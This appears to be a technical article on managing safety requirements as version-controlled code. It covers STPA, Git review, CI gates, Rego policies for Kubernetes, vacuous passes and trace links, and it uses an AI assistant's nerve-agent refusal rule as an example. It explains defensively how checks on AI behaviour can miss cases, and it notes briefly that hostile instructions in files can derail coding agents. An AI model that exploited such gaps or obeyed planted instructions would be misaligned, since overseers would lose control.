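# Safety requirements as version-controlled code: how the practice works and how it fails

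## What it means to keep a safety requirement in version control

A safety requirement states what a system must or must not do so that a named harm stays acceptably unlikely. Version control is software that stores every recorded version of a set of files, along with who changed what and when. Programmers have long used it for source code, and some teams now use it for safety requirements too. They write the requirements as plain text files, keep them beside the code, and use automatic checks to test the product against them. Parts of this practice are called "requirements as code" (keeping requirements as structured text files that tools can check) and "policy as code" (writing rules so that a program can evaluate and enforce them).

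When a requirement is kept in a word-processor file, copies tend to end up in emails, in contracts and on laptops, and after a year nobody can say which one is binding. If the requirement is kept in a shared store with a full history, people can look up the binding version. They still have to check separately whether the system obeys it, and much of the confusion about the practice comes from treating these two questions as one.

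### From a hazard to a requirement

Safety requirements come from hazards. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains how to derive them using a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst lists the losses that the people involved will not accept, such as deaths, and then the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. To turn a hazard into a safety constraint, the analyst should "simply invert the condition". For example, the hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes the constraint that aircraft must satisfy those standards. Bracketed codes record which hazard each constraint addresses and which losses each hazard can cause.

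Suppose a company runs an AI assistant for the public and worries about chemical weapons. The loss is people killed in an attack. The hazard is that the assistant gives a user workable instructions for making a nerve agent. Most people who received such instructions would do nothing with them, but the definition of a hazard only requires that a loss would follow in the worst case, such as when the user has a laboratory and wants to hurt people. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the assistant must not give users workable instructions for making a nerve agent. This fits one of the standard forms in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020): "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E". Here the controller is the assistant, the command is the answer, and E covers every conversation.

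Somebody then writes the constraint as a rule, in the wording that AI companies tend to use: *the assistant must refuse requests for instructions to make a nerve agent*. This shifts the meaning slightly, from what the assistant provides to what users request. An assistant could follow the rule and still break the constraint by volunteering a synthesis step in a reply about the history of pesticides, or by answering ten innocent-looking questions whose answers together amount to instructions. Refusal is also a particular solution, and Leveson and Thomas advise against building one into a constraint at this stage because it can hide better ones. They also warn against defining a hazard with the word "unsafe", which is circular. "The assistant must refuse harmful requests" has the same defect, because nobody can test it until somebody decides which requests are harmful.

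Requirements for conventional software can look much the same. NASA's *SWE-134*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, requires safety-critical software to reject out-of-sequence commands when executing them could cause a hazard. Like the nerve-agent rule, it requires software to refuse certain inputs, but a short program can decide whether a command is out of sequence, while deciding whether a question amounts to a request for weapon instructions takes judgement. Under *SWE-205*, in the same handbook, assurance staff confirm that software requirements trace to the hazards they address and to one or more tests. Engineers call each of these recorded connections a trace link.

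### From a document to a repository

The nerve-agent rule probably begins as a sentence in a policy document. To bring it under version control, an engineer copies it into a text file, gives it an identifier such as SR-014, and saves the file in a repository, which keeps every recorded version of each file. Saving it there creates a commit, which is a recorded set of edits with an author, a time and a message explaining the change.

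Some months later a chemist on the staff notices that the rule does not mention precursors, the chemicals from which a nerve agent is one step away. She edits a parallel copy of the files, called a branch, and commits the edit there. The version-control program can then show a diff, the line-by-line difference between the two versions:

```
- SR-014: The assistant must refuse requests for instructions to make a nerve agent.
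+ SR-014: The assistant must refuse requests for instructions to make a nerve agent or its immediate precursors.
```

She opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her commit into the main version. Colleagues read the diff, comment on it and approve it or ask for changes. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project hosted there can name "code owners" for particular files and require an owner's approval before anyone merges a pull request that changes them. A company might make its safety lead the owner of the requirements file.

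Besides human review, each proposed change goes through continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests it automatically, usually on a server. If the team makes one of those tests compulsory, it becomes a gate, which must pass before a change can merge, deploy or go out in a release. For the chemist's edit, the gate might only confirm that SR-014 still has an identifier and a link to a hazard. For a pull request that changes the assistant itself, such as a switch to a newer model, the gate might send the assistant two hundred requests for nerve-agent instructions and fail if it answers any of them. Nothing automatically keeps those requests in line with the sentence in SR-014. How well they match it depends on the people who wrote them, and after the chemist's edit somebody has to remember to add requests about precursors.

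On GitHub, a change can get through a required check even if the check never ran, because GitHub accepts a status of "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "successful".

The history stays available after a change has merged. *FLOSS for safety*, a paper by Platschek and McGuire from around 2010 on using the version-control program Git for safety-critical development, describes a command that shows who last edited each line of a file. Another command attaches a label to a commit (the paper's example is "review april 1 2010"), so the next reviewers know which version was last reviewed and can use a diff to see everything that has changed since. The paper also describes hooks, small scripts that Git runs at set moments and that can reject a commit. Developers can skip a hook on their own machines by adding one option to the commit command, which is a good reason to run important checks on a server.

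These mechanisms work the same way regardless of the content of a change. If the chemist had deleted the words about precursors instead of adding them, Git would have stored that commit just as it stored this one.

### Four things that look alike in a repository

The nerve-agent rule might appear in four files in the company's repository. All four have a history, diffs and reviewers, but they differ in what happens when the assistant breaks the rule.

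| Form | How the nerve-agent rule appears | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned document | A paragraph of prose under a heading on weapons | People who read it and act on it |
| Structured requirement | A record with an identifier, the rule, its hazard and its tests | A tool that rejects incomplete records but never looks at the assistant |
| Executable check | A script that sends test requests and scores the answers | The CI server, if the team has made the check a gate |
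| Instruction file | A sentence in the text that the model reads before it starts work | Nothing outside the model |

The best-known versioned document in AI is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It separates hard rules from defaults that users and developers can override. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the primary audience is human. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Approval does not change any model, and OpenAI aims to keep the text up to about three months ahead of what its models do. It also attributes the gap to training, which lags behind updates, cannot cover every case, and sometimes teaches something the trainers did not intend. In a conventional safety project, a requirement that the product does not meet is a defect.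 Some of the gap between the Model Spec and OpenAI's models is deliberate, so a reader cannot assume that the current model follows a given clause.

The same document also shows the beginnings of a structured requirement. In February 2025, OpenAI put the source text and a set of test prompts in a public repository, as it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. According to the notes in the *Model Spec* repository, a passage carries a short footnote tag, and a file with the same name holds the prompts that test that passage. A twenty-line script could therefore list every tag that has no matching file, which nobody could do reliably by reading, though it would not show how the model behaves.

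The company needs an executable check for that. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built from its Model Spec. It has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, each prompt with a short rubric that defines compliance in that case. The model under test answers each prompt, and a second model grades the answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The median is the score, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. By this measure, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

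These figures are averages over very different clauses, from tone to dangerous content, and Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The suite has fewer than three prompts per clause, most of them everyday requests and none designed as an attack, so it is a weak test of how well the nerve-agent rule holds up against a determined user. It is also only a measurement. To serve as a gate, it would need a threshold and a consequence for missing it, and choosing the threshold is itself a safety decision. With a threshold of 90% overall, none of the six models that Guo and Wolfe report would have passed.

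Instruction files are the easiest of the four to mistake for enforcement, because they are written as commands. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tools and proposes commits with little supervision. Many coding agents start each session by reading a file of standing instructions from the repository. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads CLAUDE.md, and several others read AGENTS.md. Anthropic's documentation describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or conflicting.

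Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that for something that absolutely must not happen, "an instruction is the wrong tool". The model will usually follow an instruction, but it can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads during a task contains hostile instructions. Anthropic recommends permissions, which block particular tools or commands outright, or hooks, which are handlers that run at fixed points, such as just before the agent uses a tool, and can block the action. Some hooks, however, hand the decision to a model, so although the hook always runs, its verdict is a judgement call, like the grader's in OpenAI's test suite.

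The same guide advises teams to give the instruction file an owner and to review changes to it like code. This is sensible, but it also helps explain the confusion, because a sentence in CLAUDE.md that has gone through a pull request, two approvals and a passing CI run can look as official as a gate. The review controls changes to the sentence, but the agent may still not follow it.

### Where the practice came from

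Engineers wanted controlled versions of requirements decades before they had software for the job. The US Air Force issued a manual on configuration management in 1962 and revised it in 1964, the same year NASA produced one for the Apollo programme, according to the chronology in *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications*. *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect* (Bashaw and Gardella, 1967), a report on the Air Force's experience with its manual, defines configuration management as managing a system's technical requirements and changes to them. It relied mainly on the baseline, an approved version that served as the reference point for everything later. This work was done on paper and was slow. One project office had divided its system into 115 items, each with its own specification, and a small staff then had to review, correct and approve them all.

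The report on the fire that killed an Apollo crew during a ground test in January 1967 shows why the practice is worth the effort. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* names an electrical arc as the most probable cause and does not blame the paperwork for the fire. But it also lists management problems, including 22 recent engineering orders missing from the configuration records, a test specification that nobody had updated since August 1966, and disagreements between the contractor's specifications and NASA's about which flammable materials could go into the spacecraft and where. When two specifications disagree, an inspector who finds flammable material in the cabin cannot tell whether it is allowed.

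Software came under the same discipline soon afterwards. The 1970 edition of NASA's *Apollo Program Configuration Management Manual* has a section on identifying and controlling computer programs, and the full title of the U.S. Air Force manual *Systems management* (1971) also includes them. In 1998 the international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, made the requirement explicit. In the passage that Platschek and McGuire quote, developers must give a unique identification to every item that matters to safety, starting with the safety analysis and the requirements. They must also prevent unauthorised changes, analyse the impact of each proposed change, record who authorised it, and be able to rebuild earlier baselines. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, explains that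 such records are needed because nobody can keep in their head everything that a safe decision about a complex system requires. The record therefore has to run without gaps from the high-level requirements down to the design and include the reasons for each decision.

Linus Torvalds wrote Git in 2005 to manage the source code of the Linux kernel, not to meet a safety standard. It still meets several of these demands with little extra work, especially keeping a history and rebuilding old versions. It doesn't perform impact analysis, and it records an approval only if people have a procedure for giving one.

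The idea that a file could control a system as well as describe it came from people who run servers. They wrote text files describing the machines and networks they wanted, and tools such as Puppet (2005) and Terraform (2014) changed the real ones to match. A bad edit could then damage a running system within minutes, so teams began to check edits automatically before applying them. This need led to policy engines, which are programs that check a proposed configuration against written rules. Open Policy Agent, a widely used one, dates from 2016.

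The most recent wave began in 2025 with coding agents. Developers found that what they told an agent in a chat window vanished when the session ended, so they started to commit written specifications for the agent to read before it wrote any code. GitHub, Amazon and Fission AI built tools for this (Spec Kit, Kiro and OpenSpec, respectively). In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 such files from 73,030 public repositories, nearly all of them first committed in 2025 or later. They note that writing the specification first is an idea about fifty years old, and that it used to fail because specifications took long to write and soon went stale. An agent removes much of the work of writing, because it can help draft a specification in minutes and can read ordinary prose. The developers in the study used these files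 mainly to plan new features, so although the count shows roughly how common it has become to commit a specification, we can infer very little from it about how many contain a safety requirement.

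## How a written rule becomes an automatic check

With policy as code, a programmer restates a sentence from a requirements file as a rule that a policy engine can evaluate, and other software consults the engine whenever a relevant case comes up. Organisations used to apply such rules by hand or write them into the application. Di Martino, D'Angelo and colleagues explain in *Review of Policy-as-code Approaches to Manage Security and Privacy Conditions* that a rule built into an application is hard to reuse elsewhere, and that a mistake in it can break the whole application. Keeping the rule in its own file avoids both problems. But the engine applies the rule exactly as the programmer wrote it, which may differ from what the original sentence meant.

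### From input to action

A common example comes from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs, and starts containers in small groups called pods. Each container starts from an image, a stored template that Kubernetes downloads from a server called a registry.

Anyone can upload an image to a public registry, so many companies have a rule like *pods must run only images from the company's own registry*. This can be a safety requirement. If the company with the nerve-agent rule runs its assistant on Kubernetes, a tampered image from outside could switch off the filter that screens the assistant's answers.

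Opdebeeck, Alfadel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy as Code Adoption, Purpose, and Maintenance*, give a short version of this rule in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. With shorter names and numbered lines, it looks like this:

```
deny contains msg if {
    input.request.kind.kind == "Pod"                # 1
    some c in input.request.object.spec.containers  # 2
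    not startswith(c.image, "org.internal/")        # 3
    msg := sprintf("Untrusted image: %v", [c.image])  # 4
}
```

When somebody asks Kubernetes to start a pod, the engine receives a description of the pod as structured data, which means named fields in a fixed arrangement. Cut down to the relevant fields, the input might be:

```
{ "request": {
    "kind": { "kind": "Pod" },
    "object": { "spec": { "containers": [
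      { "name": "web",    "image": "org.internal/web:4.1" },
      { "name": "logger", "image": "docker.io/someone/logger:2.0" }
    ] } } } }
```

The rule fires only if all four lines hold for the same container. Line 1 holds because the request is for a pod. Line 2 makes the engine try each entry under `containers`. For `web`, line 3 fails because the image name starts with `org.internal/`. For `logger`, line 3 holds, and line 4 composes an error message. The engine's decision is the set of messages it has collected, which here contains only the one about `logger`. If the set is empty, the request passes the rule.

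In the arrangement Di Martino and colleagues describe, a service sends the engine a query, the engine returns a decision, and the service is responsible for enforcing it. Here the service is Kubernetes, which refuses to start the pod and passes the message back to whoever made the request. If Kubernetes didn't enforce the decision, the rule would have no effect, even with a tidy history and a full set of approvals.

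The engine can also read data stored outside the rule, such as a list of trusted registries. This lets a team add a registry without editing any Rego. But adding a line to the list can change what the rule accepts, so if code owners review only the Rego file, the requirement can change without their review.

### When the check runs, and whether it blocks

Opdebeeck and colleagues examined 70 open-source repositories to see at what point each project applied its policies. Some applied them at several points, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. In four repositories, the researchers found no evidence that anything enforced the policies.

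| When the check runs | What it examines | What a refusal prevents | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before merge, in CI | Files in a proposed change | The merge, if the check is a gate | 21% |
| At deployment | A request to start or change something in Kubernetes | The start or the change | 34% |
| At run time | A single event, such as a user's request for a record | That one action | 20% |
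| On a schedule | The system as it is running | Nothing that has already happened | 6% |
| When a person runs it | Whatever that person selects | Nothing, unless the person acts | 23% |

A check before merge tells the developer about a violation while the change is still easy to fix, but it covers only what passes through the repository. An engineer with cluster access can start a pod from a laptop. A deployment check would stop that pod, but not a bad pod that was already running when the rule took effect. The company needs a scheduled check to catch that one. One project in the sample checks its Amazon cloud account every 24 hours, so a forbidden setting there could last most of a day before anyone heard about it.

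The consequences of a violation also vary. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes engines that return "allow", "warn" or "deny". The policy library of Kyverno, an engine built for Kubernetes, has a rule much like the one above. According to Kyverno's *All Policies*, the rule covers every type of container in a pod, but the published version sets the failure action to "audit", so Kyverno records the violation and lets the pod start.

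Reporting violations without blocking them is a sensible way to introduce a rule, because a new rule nearly always catches something that people depend on, and a team will want to see the list before breaking anything. Somebody then has to set the rule to block violations. Until they do, the company is only measuring how often its pods break the requirement.

### What the registry rule lets through

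Kubernetes keeps start-up containers, or init containers, in a separate field. They run before the main containers and often prepare files for them. The following pod uses one:

```
"initContainers": [ { "name": "setup", "image": "docker.io/someone/setup:1.0" } ],
"containers":     [ { "name": "web",   "image": "org.internal/web:4.1" } ]
```

The written rule forbids this pod because one of its images comes from a public registry, but the Rego rule accepts it. Line 2 covers only `containers`, so the engine checks `web`, finds no violation and returns an empty set. Kubernetes then runs the public image inside the company's pod. The Rego rule also misses a third field, which lists the "ephemeral" containers that engineers add to a running pod for debugging.

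Opdebeeck and colleagues adapted the rule from a website for trying out Rego and use it to explain the idea, so the flaw is excusable. But the rule is short, readable and correct on the obvious test case, so a reviewer who did not know about init containers would probably approve it.

Open Policy Agent's *Allowed Images*, a ready-made policy for connecting the engine to Kubernetes, has a separate clause for each of the three fields. One of its examples is a pod in which only the init container breaks the rule. The policy also guards against a missing slash at the end of a trusted prefix. If the list contains `myregistry.azurecr.io` without the slash, an attacker can use the address `myregistry.azurecr.io.malicious.com`, which starts with the same characters. However, the sample configuration applies only to the part of the cluster named "default", so a team that copied it unchanged would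 leave the rest of its cluster unchecked.

A check can differ from its requirement in two ways. It can accept a case that the requirement forbids, which is a false acceptance, or reject a case that the requirement allows, which is a false rejection. The pod with the outside init container is a false acceptance. The sample configuration for *Allowed Images* can also produce a false rejection. It accepts names that start with `openpolicyagent/`, which is shorthand for an account on the public registry Docker Hub. If a developer writes the same image's name in full, as `docker.io/openpolicyagent/opa`, the check rejects it.

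People usually discover a false rejection within minutes, because someone whose work is blocked complains. A false acceptance causes no complaint and may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A team that only fixes the errors people report will therefore mostly make its checks more permissive.

Granting too much access and wrongly denying it can both do harm. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data in 2023. They had meant to share a single data set, but the download link gave full control of an internal storage account. The paper also gives the example of health care, where wrongly denying someone access can have serious consequences.

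The same paper gives some idea of how much a well-formed rule can differ from a correct one. The researchers took 228 public repositories that each use one of three policy languages, OpenFGA, Cedar or Rego, and had language models write each project's access policy from its code, comments and documentation. They fed back error messages from the language's official validator until 99–100% of the policies passed, depending on the model and language. Models from other companies then used the same material to write test requests and decide whether the policy should allow or deny each one. The policies gave the expected answer at least 98% of the time in OpenFGA, 82.0–86.5% in Cedar and only 76.3–80.2% in Rego.

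A Rego policy that had passed validation still disagreed with the expected decision on roughly one request in five. This is only an estimate of the true error rate. The researchers reviewed 390 of the test cases by hand and judged 91.5–96.9% of them correct, so some disagreements come from faulty tests. The experiment may also have missed some mistakes, because the models that wrote the policies and those that wrote the tests could have misread the same comment in the same way.

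The developers' own policies failed at an earlier stage, validation, in 40.6–55.7% of the repositories, depending on the language. Current tools may therefore reject a policy file found in a repository. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the project lets the wrong people in, because a policy can fail for a fairly harmless reason, such as syntax from an older version of the language.

One of the repositories, a bookstore application, shows why the translation is difficult. Its documentation says that publishers can view their own books. In the code, a publisher owns a book if the publisher's username is in its owner field. According to a comment elsewhere in the code, a publisher named Dante may also open a particular book belonging to William. A check based on the documentation alone would deny Dante access to that book.

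Mostofa and colleagues measured this effect on twelve repositories. With all the material, the generated policies agreed with the expected decisions 91.9% of the time. With only the documentation, agreement fell to 57.9%, mainly because rules were missing. Even so, 54 of the 55 policy statements passed the validator. Teams that turn a written policy into code without asking how the system already behaves should expect a similar problem.

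Even a rule written as a single clear sentence can lose conditions when a language model translates it into code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes what models tend to drop. A rule about "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule about anyone whose role is nurse, and conditions such as "for their team" are left out. The code still looks complete, but every lost condition makes the rule more permissive.

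One study asked Claude to translate 372 access rules from English into the policy language Rego. With a direct request, only 15.3% of the rules became code that compiled, passed a style checker and passed two kinds of automatically generated test. In most of the failures, the model returned no code at all, which is easy to notice. A pipeline that first split each sentence into parts, such as who, what and under which condition, raised the figure to 50.3%. On the 77 rules that both methods attempted, the gap was smaller, with 74.0% passing after a direct request and 90.9% with the pipeline. The pipeline builds its tests from its own interpretation of the sentence, so if that interpretation is wrong, the tests can be wrong in the same way. For this reason, the paper does not treat passing the tests as proof that the code matches the full meaning of the original rule.

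### Checks that pass because they examined nothing

Suppose the company decides to run its registry rule before merge as well as at deployment. The engineer runs the same Rego file on the configuration files in the repository. Every file passes, including one that names an image from a public registry.

At deployment, Kubernetes wraps the pod's description in a field named `request`, and line 1 of the rule checks the pod's type inside that field. A file in the repository has no `request` field, so the reference in line 1 is "undefined", and Rego treats an undefined line as one that does not hold. The rule therefore cannot fire, and the engine returns an empty set, just as it does for a pod whose images are all in order. Removing `request` from the rule would not be enough, because teams usually describe their software in a larger object, a Deployment, from which Kubernetes later creates the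 pods. Line 1 would then find "Deployment" instead of "Pod" and fail again.

A vacuous pass occurs when a check succeeds because it examined nothing. Logicians have long accepted that "every item on the list is safe" is true of an empty list. In a safety check, a vacuous pass is misleading because it looks the same as a real one.

Rego's treatment of missing values confuses its users too. In Open Policy Agent's *2025 OPA Community Survey*, respondents who had trouble learning the language mentioned the idea that "if some value is undefined the top rule is also undefined".

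Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found another version of the problem in generated code. Given the sentence "nurses are not allowed to change prescriptions", a model will often set the default answer to "not allowed" without writing a rule that denies the action. The file compiles, and the style checker accepts it. But a service that checks whether any denial applies gets an undefined answer, and if another rule lets clinical staff edit prescriptions, nothing overrides it for nurses. With the plain prompt, the model got five of eight such prohibitions wrong in this or a similar way, while the pipeline got one wrong. Eight prohibitions are too few for a reliable comparison, but the way the error occurs does not depend on the sample size.

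The nerve-agent gate, which blocks a change only if the assistant answers at least one of its two hundred test requests, could fail in the same way. If somebody moves the file of requests and the script loads an empty list, the assistant has nothing to answer and the change passes. The change also passes if the assistant's server is down and returns two hundred error messages, because those messages contain no instructions for making a nerve agent.

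Teams can guard against this fairly easily. The script can count the cases it examined and fail if the number is lower than expected. It can also include a known violation, such as a pod with a forbidden init container, and fail unless the rule rejects it. For the assistant, the known violation would be a stored reply that contains forbidden instructions, which the scorer must flag.

A stricter approach is to treat missing evidence as a failure. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes such a design by Butt and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model moves to the next stage of the pipeline only if the required evidence exists and satisfies the rules. Engineers say such a gate "fails closed". It will sometimes hold up a good release because a log file is missing, which teams under deadline pressure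 may find hard to accept.

### Requirements that resist encoding

The registry rule governs how a name is spelled, so it is about as easy to encode as a requirement can be. A requirement that operators respond within a "reasonable" time, or that safeguards be "proportionate" to the risk, is much harder to encode. Nirujan and colleagues call this the "Policy-to-Code Gap". Principles such as fairness or human oversight do not specify what developers should build, what they should measure or what result should make somebody intervene. Two teams can encode the same principle differently and both pass their own checks.

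Teams usually replace a word that is hard to check with a number. The policies that Opdebeeck and colleagues catalogued include a monthly spending limit of $100 for a development team and a requirement for two approvals on each pull request, both of which a program can check. The original goals were probably reasonable spending and careful review, which the numbers only approximate, since two people can approve a change without reading it. The reason for each number should be written next to it, because a later reader will otherwise see only "100" or "2".

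A team can also let a language model make the judgement, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec test suite. The word "reasonable" can then stay in the rule, but the team has to find out how often the model is wrong and whether it is usually too strict or too lenient.

In other cases the requirement is clear enough, but the input does not contain the facts needed to decide whether it has been met. In *Assessing the adoption of security policies by developers in terraform*, Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2025) collected 682 written security guidelines for the three largest cloud providers. They looked for matching checks in two popular scanners, which examine the text files that describe a company's cloud set-up. In Checkov, one of these scanners, they found matches for 287 of the guidelines. They note that not every guideline can become a recognisable pattern in code. For some of the unmatched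 guidelines, though, it may be that nobody has written the check yet. The two scanners also cover different rules, so a project can pass one and fail the other.

A scanner can, for example, miss encryption of stored data. In the 812 projects that Verdet and colleagues scanned, only about a quarter of the relevant resources had encryption switched on in the configuration. But a team can encrypt its data before uploading it, which the configuration file would not show. The scanner would then report a violation even though the data is safe.

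Limits on rare failures are hard to check because confirming them takes a very large number of tests. Suppose the nerve-agent requirement tolerated at most one usable answer per million requests. If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, and each test request is drawn independently from the requests people actually make, the chance of seeing no failures in two hundred requests is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1.5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, two hundred requests without a failure are compatible with an assistant that gives a usable answer once in every 67 requests. In general, *n* trials without a failure can only rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*, so confirming a limit of one in a million would take about three million requests without a failure. The calculation also overstates the assurance that the test provides, because it assumes random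 requests, whereas attackers keep trying until they find one that works.

Supporters of policy as code reasonably reply that a partial check is better than a handbook nobody reads. The registry rule always stops the most likely mistake, which is a developer copying an image name from a tutorial into the main container list.

The reply is less convincing for deliberate attacks, since anyone who can read the rule can see what it doesn't cover. It also depends on people continuing to do what they did before the check existed. If reviewers used to ask where each image came from and now look only for the green tick, the pod with the outside init container is more likely to get through. It is unclear how often this happens, because the adoption studies count and classify policy files but don't measure what reviewers have stopped doing.

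Nirujan and colleagues report that when monitoring tools keep raising alerts that call for no action, people come to ignore the tools or switch them off. A partial check that raises many needless alerts can therefore be worse than one that covers less but raises few.

It helps to name a check after what it tests. "Main containers use org.internal" is an accurate name for the Rego rule. If the rule were called "Images are trusted", people might assume that someone had dealt with init containers too. The requirement's record can then list what the check leaves out and who reviews it.

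### Who uses policy as code

In one of the largest surveys of the practice, Opdebeeck and colleagues searched GitHub in late April 2025 for files belonging to nine policy tools and found about 105,000 candidates. After removing copies, false matches, demonstration projects and repositories with little activity, they had 10,560 policy files in 499 repositories. Open Policy Agent was the most common tool, with files in 225 of the repositories. Policy files made up a median of 0.65% of a project's files, and a typical one had 45 lines. Projects add them at every stage of development. The median project had made 43% of its commits before its first policy file appeared, while 28% of projects had one within the first fifth of their history.

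To learn what the policies were for, the researchers extracted 3,957 policy descriptions from a sample of the files and sorted 2,251 of them into 12 categories. The rest were too vague to categorize. Some were little more than the word "check", which makes it hard to decide later whether the policy still matters.

Three categories cover about 77% of the policies that could be sorted: cloud services (40%), containers and virtual machines (25%) and security (11%). Monitoring, software development, databases and networking each account for 5% to 6%. Scheduled jobs, configuration scripts, information about the policies themselves, intellectual property and spending are each below 1%. The intellectual-property category seems to consist of a single policy, which requires "compliance with intellectual property rights", and it is unclear what a program could examine to check that.

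None of the 12 categories is about AI models, and the researchers suggest AI as a field for new tools. AI developers may still have had automatic gates in 2025. The search covered tools built mainly for cloud infrastructure, so it would have missed teams that block releases with an ordinary test script and companies that keep their code private, as the leading AI developers mostly do. The data is also more than a year and a half old, and by the end of 2025 the Open Policy Agent project was asking its users how they applied the engine to generative AI. Still, the finding shows that in early 2025 newcomers had hardly any public policy code for AI behaviour to copy.

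Foalem and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. They studied 399 repositories, also with nine tools, only some of which were the same. Six of the projects dealt with operating machine-learning systems and one with AI research, together less than 2%. The largest group, at 37%, consisted of documentation, tutorials and demonstrations, which Opdebeeck's team had tried to filter out. Many of the projects in this group may not depend on their policies for anything.

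Security accounts for 65.4% of policies in one study and 11% in the other, probably mostly because the studies sort policies differently. Foalem and colleagues classify a policy by its purpose and put many checks on containers and other resources under security. Opdebeeck's team classifies a policy by the kind of thing it governs, so the registry rule could count as security in one study and as a container policy in the other. Neither study has a category for safety requirements, meaning rules that trace to a named harm, so neither security figure can be used as the share of policies that are safety requirements.

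The best overview for machine-learning teams is the November 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues, which describes several designs that check much more than container names. Nweke and Yeng link each legal obligation to a technical control, an executable check and the evidence the check produces, and a model cannot advance without that evidence. Eraganeni and colleagues adjust the gate to the risk, so that a high-risk model needs a fairness evaluation and a person's approval while a low-risk one faces lighter requirements.

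Many of the 44 studies present an architecture or a prototype, but far fewer test one over a long period in a working organisation. The field's boundaries are also unclear. When two of the reviewers judged which full papers belonged in the review, their agreement score was only 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The final set even includes Opdebeeck's survey, which found no category of AI policies.

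Studies of what developers do are less encouraging than the designs. The review cites a study by Zampetti and colleagues of 53,925 open-source repositories, in which simple tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for checking a model after deployment. It also cites an earlier study by Foalem and colleagues of 85 machine-learning projects that use special libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Even in those projects, developers mostly logged training metrics and system performance and rarely kept fairness results. A gate that requires a fairness score would have nothing to evaluate in most of these projects. It would then block the model or let it through, depending on how its author chose to handle missing evidence.

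## Requirements and safety cases stored beside the code

A gate can run without any record of why its rule exists, but an engineer who later edits the rule needs to know which hazard it addresses and which tests have to change with it. Trace links hold this information, and companies have mostly kept them in requirements databases on a central server. *Doorstop* (Browning and Adams, 2014) presents a free alternative that stores each requirement as a small text file in the same repository as the code.

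### What an item contains

In Doorstop's layout, with a status field added, the nerve-agent rule and its test might look like this:

```
SR-014.yml
  status: approved
  text:   The assistant must refuse requests for instructions to make a nerve agent.
  links:  HAZ-003

TEST-031.yml
  status: approved
  text:   Send the 200 stored requests. Fail if any reply contains usable instructions.
  ref:    test_refuses_nerve_agent_requests
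  links:  SR-014
```

The identifier stays the same when somebody rewrites the text, so links to the item keep working. The status shows whether the text is in force or still a draft. The `ref` field names a piece of code, in this case the function that runs the test.

Links point upwards, from the test to the requirement and from the requirement to the hazard, so SR-014 does not name its test. To find requirements without a test, a tool has to read every file, collect all the links and list the requirements that no test points to. In the same pass it can report links to items that no longer exist, such as those left when somebody deletes a requirement and forgets to update its test. Doorstop prints warnings for missing links and missing text. Browning and Adams used Doorstop to manage its own development and ran the validation as part of the build, but they had not yet tried it on a large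 project.

### When one end of a link changes

An edit like the chemist's addition of precursors to SR-014 requires new test requests. As a reminder to add them, a tool can flag a trace link as a suspect link, which means that the item at one end has changed since a person last confirmed that the two ends agree.

A tool can do this with fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a text that change whenever the text does. When the team first links TEST-031 to SR-014, the tool stores the requirement's current fingerprint, say `a81c`, next to the link. The chemist's edit changes the fingerprint to `e05b`. On its next run, the tool finds that the two codes differ and reports the link as suspect. A colleague opens the test, sees that none of the two hundred requests mentions precursors, adds some that do, and clears the warning by storing `e05b` next to the link.

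Clearing the link takes the same single command whether or not the colleague read the test. The fingerprint also doesn't show how much a change matters, so correcting a spelling mistake makes the same links suspect as deleting the word "refuse". If the tool fingerprints only requirements, someone can delete half the test requests without making any link suspect. To catch that, the tool must also fingerprint the file of requests.

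A mismatch also marks only direct links to the changed item as suspect. If an analyst rewrites HAZ-003, the link from SR-014 becomes suspect, but the link from TEST-031 does not, because the text of SR-014 has not changed. Change-impact analysis follows links outward from a changed item to list everything the change might affect, but it is difficult to decide how many steps to follow. If every item has three others that depend on it, four steps produce a list of 120 items, which few people would review carefully, while stopping after one step leaves out 117 of them.

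### Requirements in Git at Ericsson, RTEMS and Zephyr

*T-Reqs* (Knauss, Liebel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-documented industrial example, a department of the telecoms company Ericsson. The department used to release its product twice a year and write the requirements in advance in a commercial database. By 2017 it had about 30 teams and was releasing every month. The teams blocked one another's edits, copied the database to get around this, and then had to merge the copies back. The department looked at 16 requirements tools, found none that met its needs, and adopted an in-house proposal to keep requirements as text files in Git.

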